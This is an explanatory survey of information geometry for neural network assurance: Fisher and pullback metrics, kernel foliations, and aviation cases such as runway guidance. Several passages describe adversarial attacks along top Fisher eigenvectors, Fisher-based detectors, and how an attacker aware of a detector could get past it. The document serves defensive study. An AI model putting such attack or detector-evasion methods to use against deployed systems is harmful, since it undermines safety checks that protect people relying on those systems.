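# Fisher geometry, pullback metrics and bundles as tools for explaining and certifying neural networks

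## What must be shown about a neural network before it is trusted with a critical task?

A neural network is a chain of simple functions, linear maps alternating with fixed nonlinear ones, whose numerical settings are learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. A network that classifies photographs usually outputs a probability for each possible answer. Families of probability distributions have their own geometry, studied in a branch of mathematics called information geometry. Since about 2017, a number of researchers, many of them at ENAC, the French civil aviation university in Toulouse, have tried to use that geometry to explain what networks do and to show that they behave as intended. They are doing this because engineers have many uses for networks in aircraft but no established way yet to show that a network is safe there.

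Landing is the favourite test case. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) investigated camera-based guidance for light aircraft. Airbus also has a camera-based aid for remote airfields and places where satellite navigation fails, which Xataka's *Airbus está probando IA en una de las maniobras más delicadas* described in 2026 as still at the research stage. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, works through a hypothetical system for the moments after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a small network, which estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the runway's centreline and at what angle it points. The autopilot uses these estimates to steer. Because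 a failure could be catastrophic, the study puts the system in the strictest class of aviation software.

These networks were all tested on images from a flight simulator, and their scores depended heavily on the lighting. A network trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 on night images, so testing it only on afternoon images would not have revealed how poorly it performed at night. Training on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together reduced the night error to 15.7, which was still more than four times the error in any other light.

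Adding night images to the test set fixes that gap, but not the general problem that a test set can miss conditions the system will meet. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) notes that aviation aims for no more than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Supporting such a rate with 95% confidence through operation alone would take about three billion failure-free hours. The world's airlines make about forty million flights a year, so at two hours a flight they would need nearly forty years to fly that many hours. The margin for error is also small. A runway seen from several kilometres away may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels in locating its corners can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres.

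A network must also be shown to handle inputs that a person or a fault has slightly altered. In *Contributions à la Robustesse de l'Apprentissage Machine*, Shi-Garrier (2024) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it classified 98.9% of the 10,000 test images correctly. A search for harmful changes of at most 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, then reduced accuracy to 50% on the images the network had classified correctly. Test accuracy is an average over collected inputs, and it gives very little information about how the network performs on the worst input near each of them.

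### Explaining, accepting, verifying, certifying

Puechmorel (2023), in *Pullback Bundles and the Geometry of Learning*, distinguishes explainable AI from acceptable AI. Explainable AI is the collection of methods that let people understand how a model reaches its outputs. Acceptable AI means proving, or at least ensuring with high probability, that the model gives the intended result and withstands perturbations, whether they come from data collection or are deliberate.

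A network can be certified without being explained, and the reverse is also possible. A solver may return "property holds" without showing why, while a coloured map of the pixels that mattered may satisfy a pilot but guarantee nothing. In Puechmorel's view, both aims need a sensitivity analysis of the trained network, which describes how its output responds when its input changes. The usual remedy is to add harmful inputs to the training data, but Puechmorel objects that this helps with acceptance without providing usable tools for explanation. The hope behind the geometric work is that one analysis can serve both aims.

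The word "certified" can mislead newcomers. Machine learning papers use "certified robustness" to mean that someone has shown that small changes to a given input cannot alter the prediction. Shi-Garrier calls this verification, which means showing that a trained network has a stated mathematical property. Certification is the whole process of showing an authority that a system is safe for its intended use, and it includes reviews and tests as well as proofs. (Authorities are still writing their rules for neural networks. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the European authority, EASA, was moving towards requirements for each domain in September 2026.) A verified network may still be far from certification. For example, if its prediction is wrong at some input, a proof of robustness there shows only that the network makes the same wrong prediction at nearby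 inputs.

Certification methods for conventional software do not carry over easily to neural networks. Engineers trace each line of conventional code back to a requirement, but a network's behaviour depends on learned parameters, which nobody can match to requirements one by one. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, adds that there are often millions of intermediate computations, too many to check every path the program could take.

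### Four grades of evidence

Claims about a network's behaviour come in very different strengths, and a good deal of confusion comes from reading one kind as another.

1. A proof over a stated set of inputs: Reluplex, a solver for logical constraints, proved ten properties of early networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) recounts.
2. A statement with a stated probability: Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, put wider boxes around a runway detector's own, so as to keep errors of location within a risk level that the user chooses.
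3. An approximation valid only for very small changes: Shi-Garrier derives a condition for a stable prediction from a network's derivatives at one image, and warns that it guarantees nothing once the changes are no longer small.
4. An experimental finding: a tyre mark on a simulated runway made a negligible difference to Boeing's taxiing network TaxiNet, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

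Proof is the strongest evidence, but it takes a lot of computation. Reluplex's computing time grows exponentially with the size of the network. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) shrinks a runway classifier's images to 32 × 32 pixels to make verification feasible with current methods, while the landing network of Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues takes 224 × 224 images. Developers therefore often have to choose between a proof about a small network and weaker evidence about the network they want to fly with.

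The probabilistic statement about runways rests on conformal prediction, which starts with N past cases, each given an error score. Suppose the next case is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the N + 1 scores is equally likely. Then, as *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) sets out, the new score falls at or below the k-th smallest of the old ones with probability at least k/(N + 1). With 99 past cases, the 95th smallest score is a limit that holds at least 95% of the time. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does need exchangeability, which the first snowfall after a summer of data collection breaks. By the same formula, guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a billion requires about a billion past cases.

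Approximations for very small changes take little computation because they use derivatives that any training software already computes. Most of the geometry that follows starts from this calculus, so it gives only approximations unless someone also bounds the error. Experiments have limits too. Shi-Garrier says bluntly that testing a network against known attacks cannot rule out harmful inputs that those attacks would never find, so surviving them is mainly evidence about the attacks and only weak evidence about the network.

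### The network as a map between spaces

*Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) concerns an Airbus network that sorts grey images of 224 × 224 pixels into aircraft, vehicle, person and nothing. Its input is a list of 50,176 numbers. A classifier of this type typically computes, near the end, one unrestricted score per class, and these scores are the logits. The softmax function turns logits z₁ to z₄ into probabilities by

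pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)).

Softmax turns logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. Four positive numbers that add up to 1 define a point inside a tetrahedron. Near a corner, one class is almost certain, and at the centre all four are equally likely. The network therefore maps the space of images to a space of probability distributions.

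A much smaller network, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two logits, 10x₁ and 0, is easier to follow by hand. Its probability for the first class is 1/(1 + exp(−10x₁)), which is 0.5 when x₁ is 0.

The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. At x₁ = 0, the first probability rises by 2.5 per unit of x₁ and the second falls by the same amount, while neither changes with x₂. These derivatives approximate the effect of very small changes, so their predictions can fail for larger ones. For a step of 0.02 along x₁, the Jacobian predicts that the first probability will rise by 0.05, and it actually rises by 0.0498. For a step of 0.2, the Jacobian predicts a rise of 0.5, which would bring the probability to 1, but the true probability is 0.88.

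Statisticians often compare two distributions p and q using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over the classes, which measures how poorly q approximates p. The divergence from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.88, 0.12) is 0.43, but in the other direction it is 0.33, so it is not a distance in the usual sense, which would be symmetric. The two directions nearly agree when the distributions are very close together, and the Fisher metric is based on this near-symmetry.

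An adversarial example is an input close to a correctly classified one, but different enough to change the network's answer when a person's would stay the same. Real networks are more complicated, but suppose the Airbus network computed its "vehicle" logit as a weighted sum of pixels, with each weight 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign would then add 0.0001 per pixel to the logit. Across 50,176 pixels, that adds about 5, which raises "vehicle" from 1 to 6, above the 3 for "aircraft". Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that this arithmetic explains adversarial examples. Shi-Garrier reports Tanay and Griffin's reply that the ordinary signal in an image grows just as fast with the number of pixels, so the effect of the shifts relative to that signal stays the same. Shi-Garrier finds no consensus on any explanation.

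Adversarial examples can arise without an attacker, since sensor noise can also produce a small change in the input. They also tend to carry over between networks trained on the same task, so three runway networks meant to expose one another's errors may all make the same error.

A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does. The runway system's designers reduced each image to 8 × 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. If only the aircraft's sideways position and heading vary, the possible images form a roughly two-dimensional surface inside a 128-dimensional space. Many researchers suspect that real data in general lie near a low-dimensional manifold, though Puechmorel cautions that the true manifold, if it exists, is mostly inaccessible.

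A tangent vector describes the direction and speed of movement at one point of a manifold. For example, the rates at which the 128 pixel values begin to change as the aircraft drifts left form a tangent vector. The Jacobian maps a tangent vector at the input to one at the output.

A Riemannian metric assigns a length to every tangent vector, and this assignment may vary smoothly from point to point. On Earth, one degree of longitude spans about 111 km at the equator and half that at 60° north. Adding up these lengths along a path gives its total length, and a geodesic is a path that is the shortest between any two of its points that are close together. Between two places at 60° north on opposite sides of the Earth, the path along the parallel is about 10,000 km long, while the geodesic over the pole is about 6,700 km.

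Now to the distance between inputs. Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of the differences, treats every direction and every starting point alike, and networks do not. Here are three steps of the same length in the small network:

| Step | Euclidean length | Probability of first class | Kullback–Leibler divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.88 | 0.43 |
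| (0, 0) to (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.50 | 0 |
| (1, 0) to (1.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.99995 to 0.99999 | 0.00005 |

The disproportion can be far worse with 50,176 inputs. The shift of 0.01 in every pixel, which raised the logit by 5, has a Euclidean length of 2.24. Turning five pixels from black to white is a change of the same length, but it moves the logit by at most 0.05 with the same weights.

Euclidean distance is still useful. If the output never changes faster than some fixed rate, a short step cannot have a large effect. In the small network that rate is 2.5, so a step of 0.2 can change the output by at most 0.5; the actual changes were 0.38, zero and 0.00004. Researchers also need a measure of perturbation size, and they usually choose Euclidean length for lack of a better one. It is only a rough guide to what people notice. Shi-Garrier cites an attack that uses real raindrops on the scene,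 which changes the pixels greatly but leaves the picture looking natural. To find how a small change affects the output, one has to measure the step at its starting point, in its own direction, by how much it changes the output distribution.

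## How does the Fisher metric measure a network's sensitivity to its input?

The Fisher metric weights a change in a small probability more heavily than an equal change in a large one. Suppose a classifier shifts 0.01 of probability from one class to another. Going from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.49, 0.51) barely alters the prediction, while going from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.98, 0.02) makes the second class twice as likely. Euclidean distance gives both shifts the same length. The Fisher metric, evaluated at each starting point, makes the second shift about five times as long as the first.

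Let p₁ to p_C be the probabilities of C classes, all above zero, and let u₁ to u_C be small changes to them. The changes must add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The squared Fisher length of the change is

u₁²/p₁ + u₂²/p₂ + … + u_C²/p_C.

The first shift has squared length 0.0001/0.5 + 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0004, so its length is 0.02. The second has squared length 0.0001/0.99 + 0.0001/0.01 = 0.0101, so its length is 0.10.

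The formula follows from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The divergence from p to p + u is −Σ pᵢ ln(1 + uᵢ/pᵢ), and for small t, ln(1 + t) is close to t − t²/2. The t terms add up to −Σ uᵢ, which is zero, and the t² terms add up to ½ Σ uᵢ²/pᵢ. So for small changes, the KL divergence is about half the squared Fisher length. Swapping the two distributions affects only the smaller terms, so the divergence is nearly symmetric.

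The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the Fisher length of the shortest path between them. The square roots of a distribution's probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a unit sphere, because their squares add up to 1. Puechmorel's *Pullback Bundles and the Geometry of Learning* mentions the general version of this. The Fisher–Rao distance is twice the angle between the two distributions' points on the sphere. For (0.5, 0.5) and (0.88, 0.12), half the squared Fisher–Rao distance is 0.37, which lies between the divergences in the two directions, 0.43 and 0.33.

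Many other formulas would also give more weight to small probabilities. The reason to choose the Fisher metric is a theorem by the mathematician Nikolai Chentsov, cited in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2018), which says that the Fisher metric is the only invariant one, up to a constant factor. For example, suppose someone splits the class "vehicle" into "vehicle, heads" and "vehicle, tails" by tossing a fair coin. The coin adds no information about the image, so no length should change. Before the split, a change u in the probability p of "vehicle" contributes u²/p to the squared Fisher length. After it, each half contributes (u/2)²/(p/2), and the two add up to u²/p again. The contribution to the squared Euclidean length would drop from u² to u²/2.

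Chentsov's theorem is a good reason to use the Fisher metric in statistics, but it doesn't show that the metric measures how dangerous a mistake is. Swapping the names of two classes leaves every length unchanged. At equal probabilities, a shift from "person" to "nothing" therefore has the same length as a shift from "vehicle" to "aircraft", even though the two mistakes differ greatly in how dangerous they are for a taxiing aeroplane.

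### Carrying the metric back to the input

The Fisher metric measures changes in a network's output. A small input step v can be measured by the Fisher length of the change it causes in the output. The metric that assigns this length to v is called the pullback of the Fisher metric.

To first order, v changes the logits by Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. Write aᵢ for the change in logit i, and m for the average of these changes weighted by the current probabilities. Differentiating softmax shows that the probability pᵢ changes by pᵢ(aᵢ − m). Putting this into the Fisher formula gives

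Σ pᵢ(aᵢ − m)²,

which is the variance of the logit changes. A step matters to the extent that it moves the logits of plausible classes apart. In matrix form the variance is aᵀG_p a, where G_p has the entries pᵢ − pᵢ² on its diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere. Since a = Jv, the squared length of the input step is vᵀG_x v with

G_x = JᵀG_pJ.

(One can also let J stand for the Jacobian of the probabilities. G_p is then the diagonal matrix with entries 1/pᵢ, and G_x comes out the same.)

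G_x is the pullback Fisher metric. *Canonical foliations of neural networks* (Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel, 2022) mentions that Grementieri and Fioresi call it the "local data matrix" to avoid confusion with the Fisher information that statisticians usually compute, which uses derivatives with respect to a model's parameters. G_x uses derivatives with respect to the input.

The rank of G_x is at most C − 1. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so G_p sends that direction to zero and has rank C − 1 at most, and multiplying by J on either side cannot raise it. The Airbus runway classifier has 4 classes and 50,176 pixels. At any given image, therefore, its output responds to at most three independent directions of change. The other directions, at least 50,173 of them, make up the kernel, where the output does not change to first order. (Under some conditions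 they fit together into surfaces, the leaves of a foliation.)

However, an attacker can pick one of the three directions. To find the worst one, let e₁, e₂, … be perpendicular unit eigenvectors of G_x, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. A step of Euclidean length ε is a sum of aᵢeᵢ with Σ aᵢ² = ε². Its squared Fisher length is Σ λᵢaᵢ², which can't exceed λ₁ε² and reaches that value when the step lies along e₁. So the top eigenvector, e₁, is the most sensitive direction. Steps of equal length along e₁ and −e₁ have the same Fisher length, and Tron and colleagues choose whichever lowers the probability of the original class more.

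Random noise typically affects the network's output much less than the worst step of the same length. A random step of length ε has an average squared Fisher length of ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues, divided by the number of input dimensions. For the Airbus classifier, a random step would have to be between 129 and 224 times as long as the worst step to have the same typical effect, as far as the approximation holds. Tests with sensor noise therefore give little information about how the network responds to deliberate changes.

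The direction in which the network is most sensitive depends on how input length is measured, and here the length is Euclidean. Changing an altitude input from metres to feet can therefore change the top eigenvector even if the network stays effectively the same. For this reason, Puechmorel treats the input metric as a separate ingredient that someone has to supply.

### A worked example

As an example, we use a logistic regression network with two inputs and two classes. The probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b. We consider a point (x₁, x₂) where p = 0.9.

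The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p) = 0.09, so the gradient of p is 0.09 × (3, 4) = (0.27, 0.36). With two classes, a change u in p has the squared Fisher length u²/p + u²/(1 − p) = u²/0.09. Combining the two gives

G_x = 0.09 × [9, 12; 12, 16] = [0.81, 1.08; 1.08, 1.44],

where the semicolon separates the rows. The eigenvalues add up to 0.81 + 1.44 = 2.25 and their product is 0.81 × 1.44 − 1.08² = 0, so they are 2.25 and 0. The eigenvector for 2.25 is (3, 4), and the kernel direction is (4, −3). Moving along (4, −3) changes z by 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so in this network the output stays the same however far one goes. In a deep network it might start to change after a short distance.

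A step of length 0.1 straight towards the decision boundary changes the input by (−0.06, −0.08). The metric predicts a KL divergence of ½ × 2.25 × 0.1² = 0.0113. The step lowers z by 0.5, from 2.197 to 1.697, and p falls to 0.845. The exact divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.845, 0.155) is 0.0129. A step of the same length in the opposite direction gives an exact divergence of 0.0099. The metric predicts 0.0113 for both steps because its estimate is quadratic in the step v, so v and −v give the same value.

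So the approximation is about 12% too low in the direction that matters for safety. The gap grows with the length of the step. For a step of length 1, which crosses the boundary, the approximation gives 1.13, while the exact value is 2.26.

### Attacks and alarms

Nayebi and Ganguli applied this metric to adversarial examples as early as 2017, in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*. They noticed that parts of biological neurons act like switches, firmly on or off, and trained networks with a penalty that pushed the artificial neurons into such saturated states. An ordinary convolutional network classified 99.35% of MNIST test images correctly, but only 5.62% after an attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25. The saturated network scored 99.33% without the attack and 98.45% under it. A network trained on adversarial examples scored 83.83% under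 attack.

They then used the pullback metric to find out why. They gradually blended an image of one digit into an image of another and computed the Fisher length of each small step. The length varied smoothly in the ordinary network, but in the saturated one it was close to zero almost everywhere, with sharp peaks where the prediction switched. At those peaks only one singular value of the Jacobian grew large, compared with several in the ordinary network, so an attacker had fewer directions to exploit.

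A point can have a tiny metric and still be close to the boundary. If the weights in the logistic example are made a hundred times larger, (300, 400), then at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary z is 50, p differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻²², and the top eigenvalue is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. By the metric, the network is almost perfectly insensitive at this point, yet the boundary is less than a quarter as far away as in the original example, where the top eigenvalue was 2.25 and the distance was 0.44. Attacks that follow the gradient can easily get stuck where the output is this flat. All of Nayebi and Ganguli's attacks followed the gradient, including one that ran for 30 million steps without success, so they may have got stuck in this way.

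Zhao and colleagues turned the metric into an attack. They compute the top eigenvector of G_x and step along it, choosing the sign that increases the network's loss. They compared it with the fast gradient method, which steps along the gradient of the loss, and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed each prediction:

| Images | Mean smallest perturbation, gradient | Mean smallest perturbation, top eigenvector | Share fooled, gradient | Share fooled, top eigenvector |
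|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.11 | 1.80 | 94.98% | 95.68% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.11 | 1.06 | 95.21% | 97.85% |
| ILSVRC-2012 (large photographs) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 100% | 100% |

The eigenvector attack needs a smaller perturbation than the gradient attack in every comparison, but on the large photographs the reduction is only 2%. This isn't too surprising, because the two attacks can differ only when there are at least three classes. With two classes, G_x has rank one and its top eigenvector is the gradient direction.

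Zhao and colleagues also prove that their perturbation is "optimal", meaning that the network does not compress it on the way to the output. But under the pullback metric, any small step perpendicular to the kernel has that property. The simpler bound λ₁ε² distinguishes the top eigenvector from these other steps.

More usefully, they found that across 800 random test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the smallest perturbation that fooled the network shrank roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the top eigenvalue. So the eigenvalue of an ordinarily trained network carries some information about how fragile a prediction is, though the plateau example shows that it can't guarantee anything.

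The eigenvalues also tend to be larger at adversarial images than at ordinary ones, and this suggested an alarm. Zhao and colleagues trained a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees, to separate adversarial images from normal and noisy ones by their top 20 eigenvalues. The usual score for such a detector is the AUC, which is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher alarm value than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On MNIST the detector's AUC was between 0.93 and 0.99 for five attacks. On CIFAR-10 it was between 0.94 and 0.99 for four of them, but only 0.80 for the fast gradient method. (Both collections have ten classes, so at most nine eigenvalues can differ from zero, and at least eleven of the twenty features carried no information.)

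A detector trained on one attack also worked fairly well on the others, with AUCs from 0.89 to 0.99 on MNIST. Zhao and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the detector, though they cite Carlini and Wagner, who got past earlier detectors by changing what the attack optimises.

In *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information*, Martin and Elster (2019) use the Fisher information with respect to the network's weights, rather than its input, to detect unusual images. They reason that a trained network's weights should suit the images it was trained for, so an image is probably unusual if a tiny change in the weights would alter the network's output a lot.

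The full matrix has a row and a column for each weight, and even a small network has about a million weights. Martin and Elster therefore summarized the matrix with a single number. One choice is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Another is the squared Fisher length of the weight change that one more training step would make if the network's own prediction were the correct label. They flagged an image when the number exceeded a threshold.

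On MNIST, an attack with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel reduced the network's accuracy from 98.5% to 52.5%, and the trace detected the altered images with an AUC of 0.94. On CIFAR-10, much smaller changes of up to 0.007 reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 0.2%, but the AUC was only 0.79. On Fruits-360, a collection of fruit and vegetable photographs in 116 classes, the AUC was 0.86. Detection was therefore weakest on CIFAR-10, where the attack reduced accuracy the most. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, who used different networks and attacks.

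The logistic example suggests what such alarms respond to. The trace of its Fisher information with respect to the weights and b is p(1 − p)(x₁² + x₂² + 1), and the top eigenvalue of G_x is 25p(1 − p). Both contain the factor p(1 − p), which is largest at the boundary, so either alarm would probably catch an attack that stops just after crossing it. An attack that keeps going until the network is confident again would bring both numbers back down. Deep networks are more complicated, and a random forest can also learn to flag unusually small eigenvalues, but an informed attacker would surely try going further past the boundary.

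Some more recent reliability indicators don't use the Fisher metric. Manovi (2026), in *Theory and Applications of Pervasive Signal Processing*, a doctoral thesis at Bologna, starts from the singular vectors of each layer's weight matrix, which are the directions that the layer amplifies most or least. She projects the layer's activity onto these directions, groups similar patterns into clusters, and checks whether the clusters that an image falls into across layers fit the class that the network predicts. She treats a poor fit as a warning sign and reports that it is associated with classification errors, unfamiliar data and adversarial changes. She also examines the method's use for detecting anomalies on board satellites, where computing power is scarce. The method needs only the activity from an ordinary forward pass, with no gradients. However, it measures whether a decision looks typical,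 while G_x measures how fast the output would change, so the method can miss fragile decisions that look typical.

### What it costs to compute

G_x can be represented by a matrix A with only C rows, one for each class, because G_x = AᵀA. Row i of A is √pᵢ times the gradient of ln pᵢ with respect to the input, which takes one backward pass through the network (the procedure that computes gradients during training). Writing out G_x in full for the Airbus classifier would take 50,176 × 50,176 entries, about 2.5 billion, and each new image would need a new matrix.

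The product in the other order, AAᵀ, is a C × C matrix with the same non-zero eigenvalues. If AAᵀw = λw with λ ≠ 0, multiplying both sides by Aᵀ gives AᵀA(Aᵀw) = λ(Aᵀw), so Aᵀw is an eigenvector of G_x with the same eigenvalue. For the Airbus classifier, four backward passes and the eigenvectors of a 4 × 4 matrix are enough to find the most sensitive direction in an input of 50,176 pixels. In the logistic example, AAᵀ is [0.225, −0.675; −0.675, 2.025], whose eigenvalues are again 2.25 and 0.

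The number of classes thus determines how much computation is needed. Zhao and colleagues used power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by G_x until it settles on the top eigenvector. Each multiplication needs only the gradients, so G_x never has to be stored in memory. On CIFAR-10 this took 0.28 seconds per image, against 1.49 seconds for the full matrix. On ILSVRC-2012, which has 1,000 classes, the full matrix was infeasible and power iteration took 48 seconds. They reduced this to about 3 seconds by sampling classes according to their probabilities, with about a fifth as many draws as classes, and report no loss of effectiveness. A camera that guides an aircraft delivers many images per second, so even 3 seconds would be too slow for a check in flight.

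Martin and Elster use a cruder shortcut, merging all classes except the predicted one into "everything else", so the amount of computation no longer depends on the number of classes. Doing the same to G_x would reduce its rank to one, and it would no longer measure any movement of probability among the other classes.

### Transformers and their vocabularies

Transformer language models predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) by assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary, so they have far more classes than an image classifier. Their input is text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Researchers therefore pull the metric back to a hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text at an intermediate layer.

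Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, did this for GPT-2 Small and for two models with about eight billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. Hidden states have 768 numbers per token in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in the other two. The larger models choose among roughly 100,000 tokens, so running a backward pass for each possible token would be impractical, and AAᵀ would have about ten billion entries.

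The logits are a fixed matrix W times the final hidden state, so 4,096 numbers determine all 100,000 logits. The metric on that final state, WᵀG_pW, is only 4,096 × 4,096. (*A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) also derives the metric for this kind of output layer.) The network's width therefore limits the rank, and the vocabulary size hardly matters. Pulling the metric back through the earlier layers would still take thousands of passes for each step, so Wang and colleagues computed it exactly only for GPT-2 Small. For the larger models, they kept the roughly 1,000 tokens that carry most of the probability, estimated the 50 strongest directions by a randomised method, and reused the same Jacobian from step to step. This reduced the computation to a few hundred partial forward passes per case.

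The measured metrics were very uneven. The effective rank is a count of directions that equals the full dimension when all eigenvalues are equal, and 1 when a single eigenvalue dominates. In GPT-2 Small, its median was 18 at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11, out of 768. In the larger models it was between 3 and 6 out of 4,096, although the approximation keeps only 50 directions, so it could not have exceeded 50.

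Wang and colleagues used the metric for steering, which means adding a vector to a hidden state to change one aspect of the output, such as turning "run" into "runs", while changing everything else as little as possible. They solved for the vector that achieves the desired change at the smallest Fisher length. To isolate the metric's contribution, they repeated the procedure with the Euclidean metric. The unwanted change in the other tokens' probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was larger with the Euclidean metric by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama and 2.45 in Qwen. The figures for the two larger models come from early and middle layers, and at the deepest layers tested the difference was no longer significant. This is decent evidence that the Fisher metric captures something real about transformers, though all three test concepts were verb endings.

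Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, tested the approximation by disturbing hidden states and comparing the resulting KL divergence with half the squared Fisher length of each disturbance. The two agreed well for moderate disturbances, where the divergence was large enough to measure reliably. At almost every layer, disturbances along the top eigenvectors changed the output by orders of magnitude more than equally long ones in the remaining directions.

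The metric did much worse at predicting changes in the ordinary training loss, which compares the output with the actual next token. The first-order term dominated those changes, so the gradient predicted them almost by itself. The Fisher metric did worse because it measures movement away from the network's current prediction and does not depend on the correct answer. A network that gives the same wrong answer to every input therefore has a pullback metric of zero.

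Wang and colleagues derived a radius within which the error of the quadratic approximation is guaranteed to stay below a chosen fraction, and checked it on small artificial models. The typical step in their experiments was about 240 times longer than that radius, yet the directions they computed were still almost perfectly aligned with the exact ones. The metric therefore seems to work for choosing a direction well beyond the guaranteed radius. But the predicted size of the change, which a safety argument depends on, is not guaranteed to be accurate at that distance.

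## What do the directions that leave the output unchanged say about the data?

A straight step in a kernel direction usually changes a network's output slightly, because the kernel varies from point to point and soon no longer contains the step's direction. A path that moves in a kernel direction at every point keeps the output exactly constant, however long it is. All the inputs that such paths can reach from an image form its kernel leaf, and these leaves together make up the kernel foliation.

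The slides for Tron's doctoral defence, *The Geometry of Neural Networks* (2025), illustrate this with a globe. The "network" maps each place to its latitude. Travelling east or west doesn't change the latitude, so the kernel direction runs east–west and the leaves are the circles of latitude, which cover the globe without crossing. The poles are exceptions because the circle shrinks to a point there. Trained networks have exceptional points too.

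A leaf is one connected piece of the set of inputs with a given output, so two inputs can have the same output but lie on different leaves. For example, if the function gave only the distance from the equator, 40° north and 40° south would have the same output, but the output would change along any path between them.

### When do directions join into surfaces?

On the globe the kernel has one dimension, and following a single direction always traces out a curve. With two or more directions, there may be no surface that fits them all. Suppose that at the point (x, y, z) someone may move along (1, 0, 0) or along (0, 1, x). From the origin, they go h units along the first, h units along the second, then h units back along the first and h units back along the second. They end at (0, 0, h²), directly above the start. But straight up is not an allowed direction at the origin, so no surface through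 the origin can have the allowed directions as its tangents. (Drivers rely on the same effect when they park. A car can't move sideways, but a sequence of driving and steering shifts it sideways anyway.)

Frobenius's theorem gives a test for whether a field of allowed directions joins into leaves, provided the field varies smoothly and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. The test uses small loops that move along one allowed direction, then a second, then back along the first and back along the second. Such a loop may not quite close. The directions join into leaves exactly when the gap between start and end always lies, to leading order, in an allowed direction. This leading-order gap is the Lie bracket of the two directions.

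Kernel directions pass the test automatically if the network is smooth and its rank is constant. No leg of the loop changes the output, so the gap at the end must also lie in a kernel direction.

The directions perpendicular to the kernel needn't pass. There are at most C − 1 independent ones, and the gradients of the class probabilities span them. If they do join, their leaves form a second, transverse foliation, which crosses the kernel leaves at right angles. Grementieri and Fioresi (2021), in *Model-centric Data Manifold*, proved that they join locally in classifiers built from ReLU neurons, which turn an input t into max(0, t), provided that the rank is constant. (Shi-Garrier describes this as a theorem about the kernel, but it concerns the perpendicular directions.)

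A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and within each region the same neurons are switched on. Every logit there is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the differences between the classes' weight vectors are the same throughout the region. These differences span the directions perpendicular to those that leave the output unchanged. The foliations along both sets of directions therefore consist of flat, parallel sheets within each region.

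Tron and Fioresi (2024), in *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks*, checked this on networks trained on MNIST. At 100 random points, the perpendicular directions spanned nine dimensions. Adding their Lie brackets left the dimension at 9 for a ReLU network, but raised it to 44.84 on average for GeLU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, and to 45 for the sigmoid. The maximum possible is 45, because nine directions have 36 pairs and each pair adds at most one dimension. The GeLU and sigmoid networks have kernel leaves, but their perpendicular directions don't form a transverse foliation.

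Smoothing a network destroys its transverse leaves. A ReLU network also bends, but only at the folds between regions, where the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose a network has inputs x, y and z and logits x + max(0, x + y + z), y and 0. Where x + y + z is negative, the transverse leaves are horizontal planes. Where it is positive, they are tilted planes parallel to (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The horizontal plane z = 0 meets the fold along a line, and a different tilted plane starts from each point of that line. Together these tilted planes fill a solid region, so paths that follow transverse leaves across a single fold can reach a whole volume. The theorem gives leaves near each ordinary point, but they need not continue as a single surface across the network's folds.

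### The XOR square

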